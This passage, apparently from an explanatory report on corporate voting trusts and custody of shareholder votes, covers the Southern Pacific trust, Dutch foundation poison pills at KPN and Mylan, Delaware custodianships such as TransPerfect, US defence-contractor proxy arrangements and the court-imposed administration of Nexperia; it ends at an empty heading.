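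The unions lost a similar argument before the Surface Transportation Board in November 1996. They pointed to a July 1985 letter in which the parent's chairman asked whether the Southern Pacific could postpone any of its equipment programmes. In 1986 the railroad also told the parent that it planned to cut about 4,000 union jobs that year. The Board wanted evidence that the parent had actually controlled the railroad's labour policy. It noted that 139 of the 149 equipment jobs in dispute had been cut before the letter arrived, that nothing in the railroad's replies implied that it thought it was under the parent's control, and that a railroad in difficulty had its own reasons to cut costs. The jury's verdict did not bind the Board, because a company can interfere with a person's job without controlling his employer.

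Both decisions can be right. The STB was looking for evidence that the parent controlled the company, and that evidence was thin. The jury heard about managers who expected a new boss within a year or two and wanted to please him. The unions said that a sophisticated company would never put an improper order in writing, but with managers this eager, it might not need to give an order at all. A trustee is badly placed to prevent that, since it can elect independent directors and read the mail between the companies but can't change what the managers expect.

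### Refusal and a slow sale

The ICC voted against the merger on 24 July 1986, in what the Associated Press called "a surprise move" (*ICC Turns Down Merger of Santa Fe, Southern Pacific*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). The commissioners found that the harm to competition outweighed the savings, and told the parent to sell one of its railroads within two years. The trust agreement committed the parent to selling the Southern Pacific, but the ICC was willing to let it sell the Santa Fe instead. If it had done so, the trust could have ended with the parent voting the Southern Pacific's shares.

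The parent first tried to get the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) to reconsider. It signed agreements that would let rival railroads run trains over its tracks, including the kind of conditions it had previously called "deal-breakers". The ICC refused in July 1987. It said that nothing had changed except the parent's willingness to accept terms it had fought for years, and that merger applicants should not get two chances. Reopening the case would also have extended the trust indefinitely, with no assurance of approval.

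Nobody had settled what the trustee should do after a refusal. Kansas City Southern, which wanted to buy the Southern Pacific, asked the ICC to have the trustee open the railroad's books to possible buyers and choose one. The ICC declined to order the books opened, because the parent was the seller and the trustee's job was to "facilitate and assist". Commissioner Simmons objected that the ICC was being too passive, and pointed out that the ICC's own lawyers were still working out the trustee's role. By then the trust had existed for more than three and a half years. Canadian National's 1998 agreement set out in advance what the trustee should do after a refusal.

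The parent had to submit a plan for the sale by 28 September 1987. It sold the Southern Pacific to Rio Grande Industries, whose railroad, the Denver & Rio Grande Western, had been among those asking for conditions on the merger. The ICC also had to approve this purchase. The deal closed on 13 October 1988, which ended the trust and gave Rio Grande the voting rights. Kansas City Southern challenged the approval in the Fifth Circuit and lost in *Kansas City Southern Industries Inc v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1990).

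The trustee held the votes for almost 27 months after the ICC first voted no. But two railroads were interested in buying, and the STB later feared that would not happen again.

### What state was the railroad in?

The Southern Pacific's owners changed their position on whether the railroad could survive without the merger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Fe Southern Hopes to Get Back on Track*, they had warned the ICC that it could face bankruptcy if the merger failed. In September 1986, after losing the vote, they offered new evidence that its finances were getting worse. By the following summer they had stopped arguing that it was a failing firm and accepted that both railroads could survive alone.

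Most outside observers were pessimistic. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times (1986) said that the Southern Pacific was "barely breaking even" and predicted that the ruling would lead to the dismantling of both railroads. The Los Angeles Times' *Gradison blasted the Santa Fe merger rejection* (1986) reported that the ICC's chairman, Heather Gradison, cast the only vote for the merger and called the refusal "incomprehensible", partly because of the railroads' poor prospects as separate companies.

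The most detailed figures come from the unions' case. The former parent supplied the comparison below and had an interest in showing that the railroad had not made unusually deep cuts while in trust.

| Change in employment during the trust | Southern Pacific | US railroads |
|---|---|---|
| All employees | −20.1% | −23.1% |
| Track maintenance | −5.1% | −23.8% |
| Equipment maintenance | −16.1% | −23.1% |

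So the railroad was not stripped while the trustee held it. Most of the job losses came in 1987, after the ICC had refused the merger. But a study by an outside consultant and one of the railroad's managers found that between 1978 and 1988 the Southern Pacific's revenue grew more slowly than that of other large western railroads, while its costs rose about as fast as theirs, and that it earned less per employee. The STB thought that, if anything, the railroad had been too cautious about cutting maintenance. By the time of the sale, it was selling land to cover the shortfall in its rail earnings.

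Rio Grande thus bought a weak railroad, though it was still independent and competed with the Santa Fe, as the ICC had wanted. Union Pacific took over the Southern Pacific in 1996. The trust can't be blamed for all of this. The ICC had found in 1986 that the Southern Pacific had been a marginal railroad for some years, and the study attributed much of the trouble to deregulation, stronger competition and the loss of traditional traffic. It also listed uncertainty about the railroad's future as a cause, and that uncertainty lasted as long as the trust did.

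## Can a company under attack give votes to an independent foundation?

Dutch law lets a company prepare a block of new votes in advance and leave an independent foundation to decide when to use them. The target sets up this arrangement to slow or stop a bidder, whereas in the railroad and broadcasting cases the bidder usually set up the trust so that it could pay for shares before a regulator approved the purchase. BUREN's *Dutch Cabinet proposal for 'legal time out' in case of hostile takeovers* (2018) reports that more than half of Dutch listed companies can protect themselves this way.

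### Where the votes come from

The foundation, or *stichting*, is a legal entity with no members or shareholders. Nobody owns it, so a bidder cannot buy it. Its board has all the power and often chooses its own new members. Chazen and Werdmuller (2015), in *The Dutch Poison Pill*, set out how a company uses one:

1. The shareholders authorise a class of preference shares and let the board issue them, usually before the company is listed.
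2. The company sets up the foundation and gives it a call option, which is a right to buy the preference shares at their nominal value. This is a figure in the company's articles that is usually far below the market price of its ordinary shares.
3. If the foundation's board decides that a bidder or an activist shareholder threatens the company, it exercises the option. It has to pay only a quarter of the nominal value, which it borrows from a bank. A fixed dividend on the shares covers the loan.
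4. When the threat has passed, the company cancels the shares and refunds the money. This requires a shareholder vote.

At the Dutch postal company PostNL, for example, the preference shares have a nominal value of €0.08, and the foundation would have to pay €0.02 for each.

The foundation's option usually covers as many preference shares as there are ordinary shares, less one. Suppose a company has 100 million ordinary shares trading at €20 each. On PostNL's terms, the foundation would pay about €2 million for just under half the votes in a company worth €2 billion.

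| Ordinary shares the bidder owns | Its votes before the option is used | Its votes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 30% | 15% |
| 60 million | 60% | 30% |
| 95 million | 95% | 47.5% |
| 100 million | 100% | Just over 50% |

The bidder needs almost every ordinary share to get a majority. The foundation's position is even stronger at a meeting, because many shareholders do not vote. If the holders of 70 million ordinary shares vote, the foundation has 100 million of the 170 million votes cast, or about 59 per cent, and can decide most questions alone.

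An American poison pill threatens to make the bidder's shares worth less. The Dutch version barely changes their value but takes away the control they would normally carry. The foundation then has, like the guardian in Means's example, great power over a business and hardly any stake in its profits.

Foundations rarely have to act, because a bidder that knows about the option will usually stay away or negotiate. Chazen and Werdmuller knew of only four foundations that had exercised their options in the fifteen years to 2015. Two did so against activists, at Stork and ASMI, and two against bidders, at KPN and Mylan.

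### KPN and América Móvil

The telephone company KPN got its foundation in 1994, when the Dutch state privatised the company. On 9 August 2013 América Móvil, the Mexican company controlled by Carlos Slim, announced that it would offer €2.40 a share for the rest of KPN. América Móvil already owned 29.8 per cent, according to Telecompaper's *America Movil abandons KPN takeover bid* (2013).

The foundation exercised its option on 29 August. The Dutch market regulator, the AFM, listed 4,258,098,272 new preference shares and 4,270,254,664 ordinary shares in its register (*Koninklijke KPN N.V*, 2013). The foundation paid about €255 million for the preference shares, or 6 cents a vote, which was a quarter of their nominal value of €0.24 each. América Móvil's share of the votes fell to about 15 per cent.

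The foundation, Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN (2013), complained in its announcement that América Móvil had prepared its offer without first seeking a merger agreement. It wanted the bidder to negotiate with KPN's board and the Dutch government about jobs, strategy and infrastructure as well as price. Dutch law does not require a bidder to get such an agreement, and Chazen and Werdmuller report that several commentators found the argument questionable. Some thought the foundation was trying to strengthen the board's bargaining position in the ongoing talks.

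América Móvil dropped its bid for KPN in October. It blamed the foundation, which it said had obstructed the bid "to the detriment of KPN shareholders", according to DutchNews.nl's *América Móvil drops efforts to take over KPN* (2013). Telecompaper reported that the talks had broken down because KPN wanted a higher price. The two accounts are compatible, since a board that the bidder cannot remove can hold out for a higher price.

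The foundation kept its votes for five months after the bid ended. It asked KPN to cancel its shares on 10 November, and shareholders agreed on 10 January. Dutch law then required a two-month period for objections, so KPN could not announce the cancellation until 21 March (KPN, 2014).

At the January meeting, shareholders also voted to reduce the nominal value of KPN's shares to lower the costs related to the preference shares. A majority of the ordinary shares present supported the reduction (KPN, 2014). The nominal value was later €0.04, at which the same block of votes would cost about €43 million. Shareholders therefore made the defence cheaper to use again, although they may only have wanted to save the company money.

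### Mylan and Teva

Mylan, an American drug maker, became a Dutch company in early 2015 through a merger. On 3 April, when the market already expected a bid from its Israeli rival Teva, Mylan gave a foundation an option. Teva soon proposed to buy Mylan for about $43 billion. It also bought 4.61 per cent of Mylan's shares, which Teva (2015) said would let it bring a case before the Enterprise Chamber, the Dutch court for company disputes.

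The foundation exercised its option on 23 July and received 488,388,431 shares, half of Mylan's capital. Four days later Teva dropped the bid and announced that it was buying Allergan's generic drug business instead. Teva is unlikely to have arranged a purchase of that size in four days, so the foundation may have had little influence on its decision to drop the bid.

Mylan was itself trying to buy another company, Perrigo, and Mylan's shareholders were about to vote on the plan. The foundation promised to use its votes only to "create a level playing field", according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Mylan Uses Dutch Foundation to Thwart Teva’s Takeover Bid*. Chazen and Werdmuller say that people expected it to cast just enough votes to offset Teva's. Teva had withdrawn by the time of the meeting on 28 August, and Mylan's *Form 8-K* (2015) records that the foundation cast no votes. The other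 shareholders approved the plan by about 251 million votes to 128 million. The foundation could have reversed that result, since it had more votes than all the shareholders who took part combined. On 19 September, it asked Mylan to cancel the foundation's shares.

Perrigo's board opposed Mylan's offer, but the company's shareholders could decide whether to accept it. In November the holders of more than 60 per cent of the shares refused to sell, according to Perrigo (2015). A foundation with half the votes would have made their decision matter much less.

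Mylan's shareholders may not have known what they had agreed to. In October 2015, the US Securities and Exchange Commission changed its guidance to require companies moving abroad through a merger of this kind to hold separate votes on important governance changes. Chazen and Werdmuller cite press reports that the agency thought Mylan had not properly explained the possible use of a foundation.

### Dofasco stays in the foundation

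The steel company Arcelor used a foundation to keep one business, the Canadian steelmaker Dofasco, from being sold. When Mittal Steel bid for Arcelor in January 2006, Arcelor was acquiring Dofasco, and Mittal planned to sell it to ThyssenKrupp of Germany. In April Arcelor transferred its Dofasco shares to a Dutch foundation. The foundation's directors could block a sale, so Mittal could no longer count on selling Dofasco even if it bought Arcelor.

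Mittal raised its offer, and Arcelor's board accepted a merger in June, but the foundation still held the shares. The US Justice Department wanted the merged company to sell Dofasco to protect competition in tinplate, and Mittal asked the foundation to dissolve itself to allow the sale. The foundation's directors refused in November. In February 2007 the department told the company to sell a mill at Sparrows Point, Maryland, instead.

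The directors were clearly independent of Dofasco's new owner, but they were still carrying out a plan that Arcelor had made for a fight it had since settled. In a railroad trust, the trustee must release or sell the shares after a regulator's decision. Arcelor's foundation had no similar requirement when Mittal's bid ended, so its directors could continue to block a sale that both the owner and a government wanted.

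Other companies can protect part of a group in a similar way. Greenberg Traurig's *The Dutch Defense* describes a foreign parent company that puts the option in the Dutch subsidiary that holds its European businesses. A bidder can then buy the parent without gaining control of those businesses.

### What the courts allow

The Enterprise Chamber has limited the purposes for which a foundation may use its votes. In 2007 two activist shareholders of Stork wanted to replace its supervisory board, which appointed the managers, and make the company sell some of its businesses. The foundation exercised its option to acquire shares. The court ruled that Stork had granted the option for use against hostile bidders, so the foundation could not use it against activists, and the shares had to be cancelled.

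The court did not let the activists remove the supervisory board either, because the activists were still discussing strategy with the company. It added three neutral directors to the board, and they supervised the talks that led to a settlement. These directors were arguably better placed than the foundation to broker a settlement, since neither side had chosen them.

Companies can avoid the problem in Stork by writing a broader option, and Chazen and Werdmuller say companies now do this. The Dutch Supreme Court weakened judicial oversight further in ASMI (2010). It held that a board has no duty to negotiate strategy with shareholders, and that the Enterprise Chamber could not review the foundation's decision to exercise its option in that type of proceeding. Legal commentators criticised the second holding, which may have resulted from the way the parties argued the case.

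There is no fixed limit on how long a foundation may keep its shares, according to the doctoral thesis that BUREN summarises. A court might still object to a defence that is out of proportion to the threat. KPN's foundation, Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, has a policy of using its votes for only a limited period, except in unusual circumstances. Its board wrote in *Policy of the Foundation* that managers should not ignore a change in the balance of power among shareholders for long. The policy is sensible, but the board can presumably change it.

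The hardest case had not reached a court when Chazen and Werdmuller wrote in 2015. Nobody had tested whether a foundation could block a bid that most ordinary shareholders supported and only the board opposed. (In a later dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia, it was a Dutch court that moved the votes.)

### How independent is the foundation?

KPN's agreement with Foundation Preference Shares B KPN, *Option Agreement Preference Shares B*, requires the foundation to vote "completely independently". But it also quotes the 1994 share prospectus, in which KPN had already defined the arrangement's purpose as slowing or preventing influence that "the Company considers unwanted".

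The foundation's stated purpose is somewhat more balanced. It must protect the interests of KPN and everyone involved with it, and keep out influences that would go against those interests by threatening the company's continuity, independence or identity. A takeover almost always ends a company's independence, so the foundation can treat nearly any bid as a threat, but it may stand aside if it thinks the bid would be good for KPN overall.

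KPN originally had a second option, which let it require the foundation to take the preference shares without the foundation's agreement. In 2006 KPN's shareholders declined to renew the board's authority to issue such shares, which suspended this power. According to Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN*, the vote did not affect the foundation's own option, so part of the defence remained.

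The company also arranges the appointment of the foundation's first board. Chazen and Werdmuller say these boards typically include former chief executives of large Dutch companies, law professors and corporate lawyers. They think the defence depends on finding people who share the target directors' concerns. KPN's foundation said in 2013 that all five of its board members were independent of KPN. They may well have been, but a retired chief executive with no ties to the company can still sympathise with a board facing a hostile bid.

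One member of a later board was also a deputy judge of the Enterprise Chamber, according to Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Board of the Foundation*. He would presumably not hear a case about KPN, but the overlap suggests that this professional circle is small.

The foundations have shown some independence in using their votes. Mylan's foundation did not vote on Perrigo, and KPN's asked to give up its shares within a month of the bid collapsing. There is less evidence that they are independent in deciding whether to step in, because all four exercises were against the board's opponents. A fair count would also include the foundations that considered a bid and chose to do nothing, but those decisions rarely become public.

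One side also chooses the trustee in a railroad merger, but the regulator can reject the trust, and the bidder gains nothing from the trustee's votes until it approves the merger. A Dutch board, by contrast, benefits as soon as the foundation acts. If the foundation is supposed to be neutral between the board and the bidder, the board should not choose the foundation's members and write its purpose by itself.

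### Time to negotiate, or time in office

Supporters say foundations give companies under attack more time. A bidder can plan for months and then give shareholders a few weeks to decide, while employees and customers have no vote. In 2018 the Dutch government proposed giving companies a 250-day pause during hostile takeovers. BUREN, a law firm, called this unnecessary because preference shares were already the most effective way to gain time.

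Critics reply that the same votes let managers keep their jobs when shareholders would rather sell. *Understanding the Dutch Poison Pill* (van der Graaf, 2018) reports that shareholders of the retailer Ahold Delhaize protested in 2018 after it extended its foundation's option. América Móvil made the same complaint about KPN, arguing that KPN's shareholders should have decided whether the price was fair.

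If foundations mainly buy time for negotiation, some of the bids they delay should end in better offers. Neither of the two bids that Chazen and Werdmuller describe ended that way. KPN's talks continued for several weeks after the foundation acted but produced no deal, and Teva dropped its bid within days. Mittal raised its offer for Arcelor, but the foundation protected only Dofasco, and Arcelor had other defences. These few cases cannot settle the question, especially since the option may most affect bidders who never make an offer or who negotiate from the start.

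América Móvil's shares rose by more than 6 per cent after it abandoned its bid for KPN, according to City A.M.'s *Carlos Slim gives up on a bid to buy more of*. Its investors apparently thought €2.40 was too much to pay, or that KPN was a bad purchase at any likely price. If they were right about the price, the foundation deprived KPN's other shareholders of a generous offer, although KPN's board had thought it too low.

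## What happens when a court or a government puts an owner's votes in other hands?

A court can take away an owner's votes without the owner's consent, and a government can make giving them up a condition of doing business with it. Railroad bidders, by contrast, set up their voting trusts willingly, and even Howard Hughes signed his, under pressure from his lenders. Delaware judges restrain or replace a company's managers while its owners fight in court. The US government can require the foreign owner of a defence contractor to hand its votes to Americans. Since October 2025, an administrator chosen by a Dutch court has held nearly all the shares of the chipmaker Nexperia, against the wishes of its Chinese owner.

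### Two boards for one company

Sometimes two groups each claim to be a company's board. For instance, the holders of most of the shares may sign a document removing the directors, and the directors may reply that some signatures are invalid. The company's bank then doesn't know whose instructions to follow.

Section 225 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a shareholder or director ask the Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, to decide who lawfully holds office. These cases move quickly, and the court decides little else and doesn't consider who would run the company better. In *Genger v. TR Investors* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the Court of Chancery had exceeded its authority by using such a case to settle who ultimately owned some of the shares.

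While a court decides who lawfully controls a company, it usually leaves the sitting directors in place under a status quo order, which limits what the company's managers may do. A typical order lets them carry on ordinary business, such as paying staff and filling customers' orders. They may not issue shares, sell important assets, take on large debts, amend the bylaws or replace senior officers unless the other side agrees or the court gives permission. Some orders instead require several days' notice, to give the other side time to object.

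The ban on issuing shares is especially important. Suppose a challenger owns 5.5 million of a company's 10 million shares. If the directors sold 2 million new shares to a friend, the challenger's stake would fall from 55 per cent to about 46, and he could lose the next board election even if he won his case.

A status quo order has no trustee. The incumbents keep their offices and their access to the company's computers, so the order works only if they obey it. While Arie Genger was fighting for control of the fertiliser company Trans-Resources, a status quo order barred the destruction of its records. He had an adviser wipe the unused space on company computers, where deleted files can survive, which permanently erased whatever was there. In 2009 the Court of Chancery held him in contempt, ordered him to pay legal costs and made his case harder to prove, and the Supreme Court later upheld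 the contempt finding.

### TransPerfect and the casting vote

A quick ruling on who holds office does not help if two owners have equal rights and cannot agree. Under section 226, the Court of Chancery may appoint a custodian when the shareholders are too divided to elect directors, or when the directors are so divided that the business faces irreparable injury and the shareholders cannot break the tie. The custodian has a receiver's powers, but the job is to continue the business unless the court orders otherwise.

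The translation company TransPerfect is the best-known example. Elizabeth Elting owned half of it, and her co-founder Philip Shawe and his mother owned the other half. Elting and Shawe were the only directors, and they fought over hiring, pay, acquisitions and how much profit to distribute. Elting went to court in 2014, and in August 2015 Chancellor Andre Bouchard ordered a custodian, the corporate lawyer Robert Pincus, to sell the company. Until the sale, Pincus would sit as a third director and could cast the deciding vote on important matters.

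TransPerfect was profitable, so this was an unusually strong remedy. Bouchard had considered leaving a custodian in place to break ties, but that would have involved the court in the company's affairs indefinitely. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld him in February 2017 by four votes to one. Justice Karen Valihura dissented, arguing that the court should have tried less drastic measures before forcing the owners of a solvent company to sell it. Her objection is serious, because section 226 treats a sale as the exception. But a temporary tie-breaker seems unlikely to have helped two owners who showed no sign of ever agreeing.

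Shawe, who had opposed the sale, won the auction. He agreed to pay $385 million for Elting's half, which valued the company at $770 million. The courts approved the deal over Elting's objections, and it closed in May 2018, about four years after she first sued.

The process was expensive. The court ordered Shawe to pay $7.1 million towards Elting's legal costs after finding that he had deleted files from his laptop and lied about it under oath. In April 2021, almost three years after the sale, the court was still approving bills from the custodian and his advisers, including about $3.2 million in that decision. The business still did well, with revenue growing from about $470 million in 2014 to about $615 million in 2017 while the founders continued to run it day to day.

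### American votes for foreign-owned defence firms

An American company needs a facility clearance before it can work with classified information. Under 32 CFR 117.11, if a foreign owner could influence the company, the government will not grant the clearance or let the company keep it until there are arrangements to address that influence. The milder arrangements leave the owner a seat on the board, while the strictest, the voting trust and the proxy agreement, take away the owner's votes.

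The main difference is that under a proxy agreement the owner keeps title to its shares and gives only the votes to proxy holders. In both cases the company can compete for any classified contract as if it had no foreign owner.

The trustees or proxy holders must be US citizens living in the United States. They need a personal security clearance at the same level as the company's, and the government must approve them. They cannot have been involved with the company, its affiliates or the owner before, unless the government makes an exception. Trustees of a defence contractor also join its board and take responsibility for how it is managed, whereas a railroad trustee can be any independent bank.

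| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Choosing managers, budgets, bids for contracts, day-to-day policy | The trustees, without the owner |
| Selling the company's assets or a large part of them | The trustees, with the owner's consent if the agreement requires it |
| Mortgaging the assets or pledging the shares | The same |
| A merger, reorganisation, dissolution or bankruptcy filing | The same |

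This division is almost the opposite of the one in Canadian National's 1998 agreement, which specified how the bank had to vote on mergers and board slates. A defence agreement can protect the owner's investment by giving the owner a veto over the few decisions that could destroy or dispose of the company, but it gives the owner no say in who runs the business.

For Defense Department contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks that the arrangement works. The trustees and cleared officers form a government security committee inside the company. The committee reports on compliance every year and meets the agency to review it. The company also needs a plan to keep controlled technology away from the owner. No outside body inspected the Bank of New York in this way when it held Illinois Central.

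The regulation also requires the company to have the organisation and finances to operate as a viable business without its owner. A foreign parent that supplies an essential component could put pressure on the company without casting a vote. Nexperia had a similar problem because half of its production depended on people loyal to its owner.

### Nexperia's owner loses its votes

Nexperia used to be part of Philips and has its headquarters in Nijmegen. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion), according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies use in very large numbers. Most of its silicon wafers come from plants in Germany and Britain. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips,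 then package and test them.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. Nobody had used the Act since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). The order barred the company for a year from moving parts of the business or dismissing executives without the government's permission. Wingtech said the order covered 30 Nexperia entities worldwide, according to Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech’s Control of Dutch Unit*.

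Karremans explained his order to parliament in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He said that the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled outside the group, and that there were plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had moved. The minister denied having taken control of Nexperia, with some justification, because his order, like a status quo order, let him stop harmful decisions but not run the company.

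The next day, the heads of Nexperia's legal, finance and operations departments asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, the court that had added neutral directors at Stork, to open an investigation and intervene at once. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang and appointed Guido Dierick as a non-executive director with the deciding vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator, whom Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) describes as a Dutch lawyer.

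The arrangement resembles a voting trust, except that the court, rather than a settlor, chose the holder, set the terms and decides when they end. Yuching Holding, through which Wingtech owns Nexperia, kept one share so it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that all the shares remain Yuching's property, and that the transfer only removes its majority of votes during the proceedings.

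The administrator may be neutral, but the people running the company had taken a side. Stefan Tilger, the finance chief who became interim chief executive, was one of the three executives who went to court. His appointment may have been unavoidable, since somebody who knew the business had to run it, but it gave the managers of the Chinese plants a reason to see the court's measures as a victory for their European colleagues.

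The government and the court both say that the minister's order had nothing to do with the court's measures, but the state joined the case to explain the order and the public interests at stake. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November 2025, while the court's measures stayed in force. Calatayud and Kirby (2025) confused the two in an early version of *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, which they had to correct because it implied that Wingtech had regained full control.

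### The Chinese plants stop obeying

China responded before the court had ruled. On 4 October its commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese plants and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, as The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reported. China began granting exemptions after President Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October. Karremans cited the renewed exports when he suspended his own order.

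By then the Chinese plants were no longer following instructions from Nijmegen. Nexperia complained in its *Update on company developments* (2025) of 14 November that they had refused to pay for wafers, opened unauthorised bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. They had also taken the companies' official seals. In China a company seal serves much the same purpose as a signature, so whoever has it can sign contracts and deal with banks in the company's name.

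Headquarters and the Chinese operation could each hurt the other by withholding what it made. The Chinese managers complained in turn that headquarters had interrupted the supply of wafers. Headquarters replied that it had shipped wafers throughout October and that the Chinese plants should have enough stock for several months. It did not claim that deliveries had continued normally after October.

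The administrator's formal control extended to the Chinese plants. He could vote the shares of the Dutch parent, whose board could give orders to the Chinese subsidiaries, and the parent owned all or nearly all of the subsidiaries' shares. If the local managers refused an order, the parent could in principle replace them. But this required Chinese banks, registries and courts to treat the new managers as the lawful ones, and a Dutch judge could not compel those institutions to do so.

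In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions without consulting colleagues, and that a conflict of interest had been handled carelessly. His lawyers had described him as a businessman trying to steer Nexperia through geopolitical trouble. The court has not yet made a final finding on whether there was mismanagement, which the investigation is meant to establish.

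The court also wrote that the rift between the Chinese divisions and the rest of Nexperia had developed after its own measures of October 2025. Custody may well have helped to cause the rift, since the local managers had to choose between their suspended chief executive and his replacements. The court may still have been right to act, because if Karremans was right about the transfers, Nexperia would have lost its European plants with Zhang in charge. But the measures preserved the company only in the countries where people obeyed them.

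### Two courts give opposite orders

Wingtech sued in the Chinese city of Dongguan in May 2026, demanding the return of control and 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) from Nexperia and its managers. In August the court there froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, including its stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries and a fifth company owned by its equipment arm. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) notes that the freeze runs until August 2029, so any deal to split off the Chinese business must wait until then unless the court lifts the freeze sooner. Nexperia said the freeze did not affect its daily operations because the subsidiaries were already outside its control.

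On 2 November the Dongguan court also barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. EFE's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda* (2026) reports a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day for disobeying. Nexperia had meanwhile prepared its own claim in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries for setting up a competing supply chain in China.

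The court-appointed officials had also begun to discuss a permanent solution. According to Wingtech, they preferred a plan called "Two Circles", in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials accused Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential talks and denied that they were trying to divide the company. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) points out that they did not mention Two Circles by name.

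The Enterprise Chamber backed the officials on 11 November 2026. It confirmed that they may look for investors, including buyers for a majority stake, and barred Wingtech from talking to such investors without the officials' written consent. Wingtech may not obstruct Nexperia's business, including its plans to license technology or add capacity. Wingtech must also withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days and may not use the Chinese order of 2 November to block a sale. Nexperia says the court found that Wingtech's actions were meant to weaken the officials and amounted to an "abuse of law".

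Wingtech says that breaching most of these duties carries a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million per duty and €300 million in total. The company says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

Wingtech's complaint about expropriation is stronger than it was in February, when the court could fairly say that it had moved the votes only temporarily. Selling a majority stake would be permanent, even if Wingtech received a fair price. The officials stress that they have decided nothing and are not currently preparing such a sale, but a search for majority investors goes well beyond looking after an owner's shares until a dispute ends.

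The officials do have a reason to look beyond the votes. On 29 September 2025, the day before the minister acted, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses on its restricted list. Wingtech was on the list and owned all of Nexperia. Sterling and Meijer of Reuters report that the United States, China and the Netherlands all later retracted their measures, but a rule of this kind could return. Such a rule depends on who owns the shares, so reducing Wingtech to a minority might protect Nexperia from it, but giving the votes to an administrator would not. The officials say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls and other policies in several countries.

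### What stood behind each holder

The holders' powers differed a great deal:

| | TransPerfect's custodian | Trustees of a defence contractor | Nexperia's administrator and director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves or appoints them | The court | The US government | The court |
| Power over management | A deciding vote on important matters | Full control of the board | All but one share, and a deciding vote on the board |
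| Power to sell the company | Yes, by court order | Only with the owner's consent, if the agreement says so | May look for investors; no sale so far |
| What the owner keeps | Board seats and the value of the shares | Profits and perhaps a veto over major deals | Ownership, one vote and access to information |

A Delaware judge can fine or jail people for contempt if they disobey. Often the judge doesn't need to, because the ruling itself determines who the directors are, and banks and employees in the United States will act on it. The Dutch court had the same advantage with Nexperia's votes, because Nexperia's parent is a Dutch company and the court could transfer its shares without Wingtech's help.

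The US government relies mainly on the threat of financial loss when it deals with foreign-owned contractors. If an arrangement fails, the DCSA can invalidate the company's clearance, which stops it from getting new classified work. An owner whose company depends on that work would lose much of what it paid for. The threat is weaker against an owner that wants the technology more than the profits, and invalidating a clearance does not recover information that has already left the company.

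The Dutch officials had neither kind of pressure in China. One €5 million Dutch penalty on Wingtech is about as much as a full year of Dongguan's daily fine, but the Dutch total stops at €300 million. That is roughly 7 per cent of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia, and an owner might accept it as the price of keeping the Chinese plants. The court would also need to find assets it could seize, and Wingtech's most obvious asset in the Netherlands is Nexperia itself.

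The dispute has still badly hurt Wingtech's finances. Yicai Global reports that its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and that it lost 623 million yuan, after a profit of 1.5 billion a year earlier. Its auditor could not verify 57 per cent of its assets, mostly because they are in Nexperia companies that Wingtech cannot access. These losses have not brought the Chinese plants back under Nijmegen's control.

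Nexperia and its former Chinese operations are now each replacing what the other provided. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers, while the Chinese operations are testing wafers from domestic suppliers. Under the American defence rules, Nexperia would have had to show that it could operate without its owner before the owner's voting rights were transferred.

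## Do independent trustees preserve the businesses they guard?

The Southern Pacific was in poor shape when it left its trust, and Nexperia split while an administrator held its shares, but two cases can't show whether custody caused the damage. Merger control offers many more cases. Regulators often let two companies merge on condition that they sell a business in which they compete. Until the sale, somebody has to look after that business for a buyer who may not have been found yet.

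The owner has a reason to neglect the business before selling it. Suppose the business would sell for 100 in good condition and for 70 after six months of neglect. If the owner expects to earn an extra 50 in later years because the sold business will be a weaker rival, neglect leaves the owner 20 better off. Regulators therefore bring in outsiders, who have three different jobs.

| Role | Job | Closest equivalent in a railroad trust |
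|---|---|---|
| Monitoring trustee | Watches the owner and reports to the regulator | The trustee, when it checks what the two companies tell each other |
| Hold-separate manager | Runs the business apart from its owner | The target's own managers |
| Divestiture trustee | Sells the business if the owner misses the deadline | The trustee, when it sells the shares after a refusal |

None of them normally takes over the owner's votes, so this is a weaker arrangement than a voting trust. The owner's motives also differ. A railroad bidder hopes to keep the company it has put in trust and wants it to do well, at least until the regulator refuses the merger. After a refusal, the bidder is in much the same position as any company forced to sell to a competitor.

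### What the regulators counted

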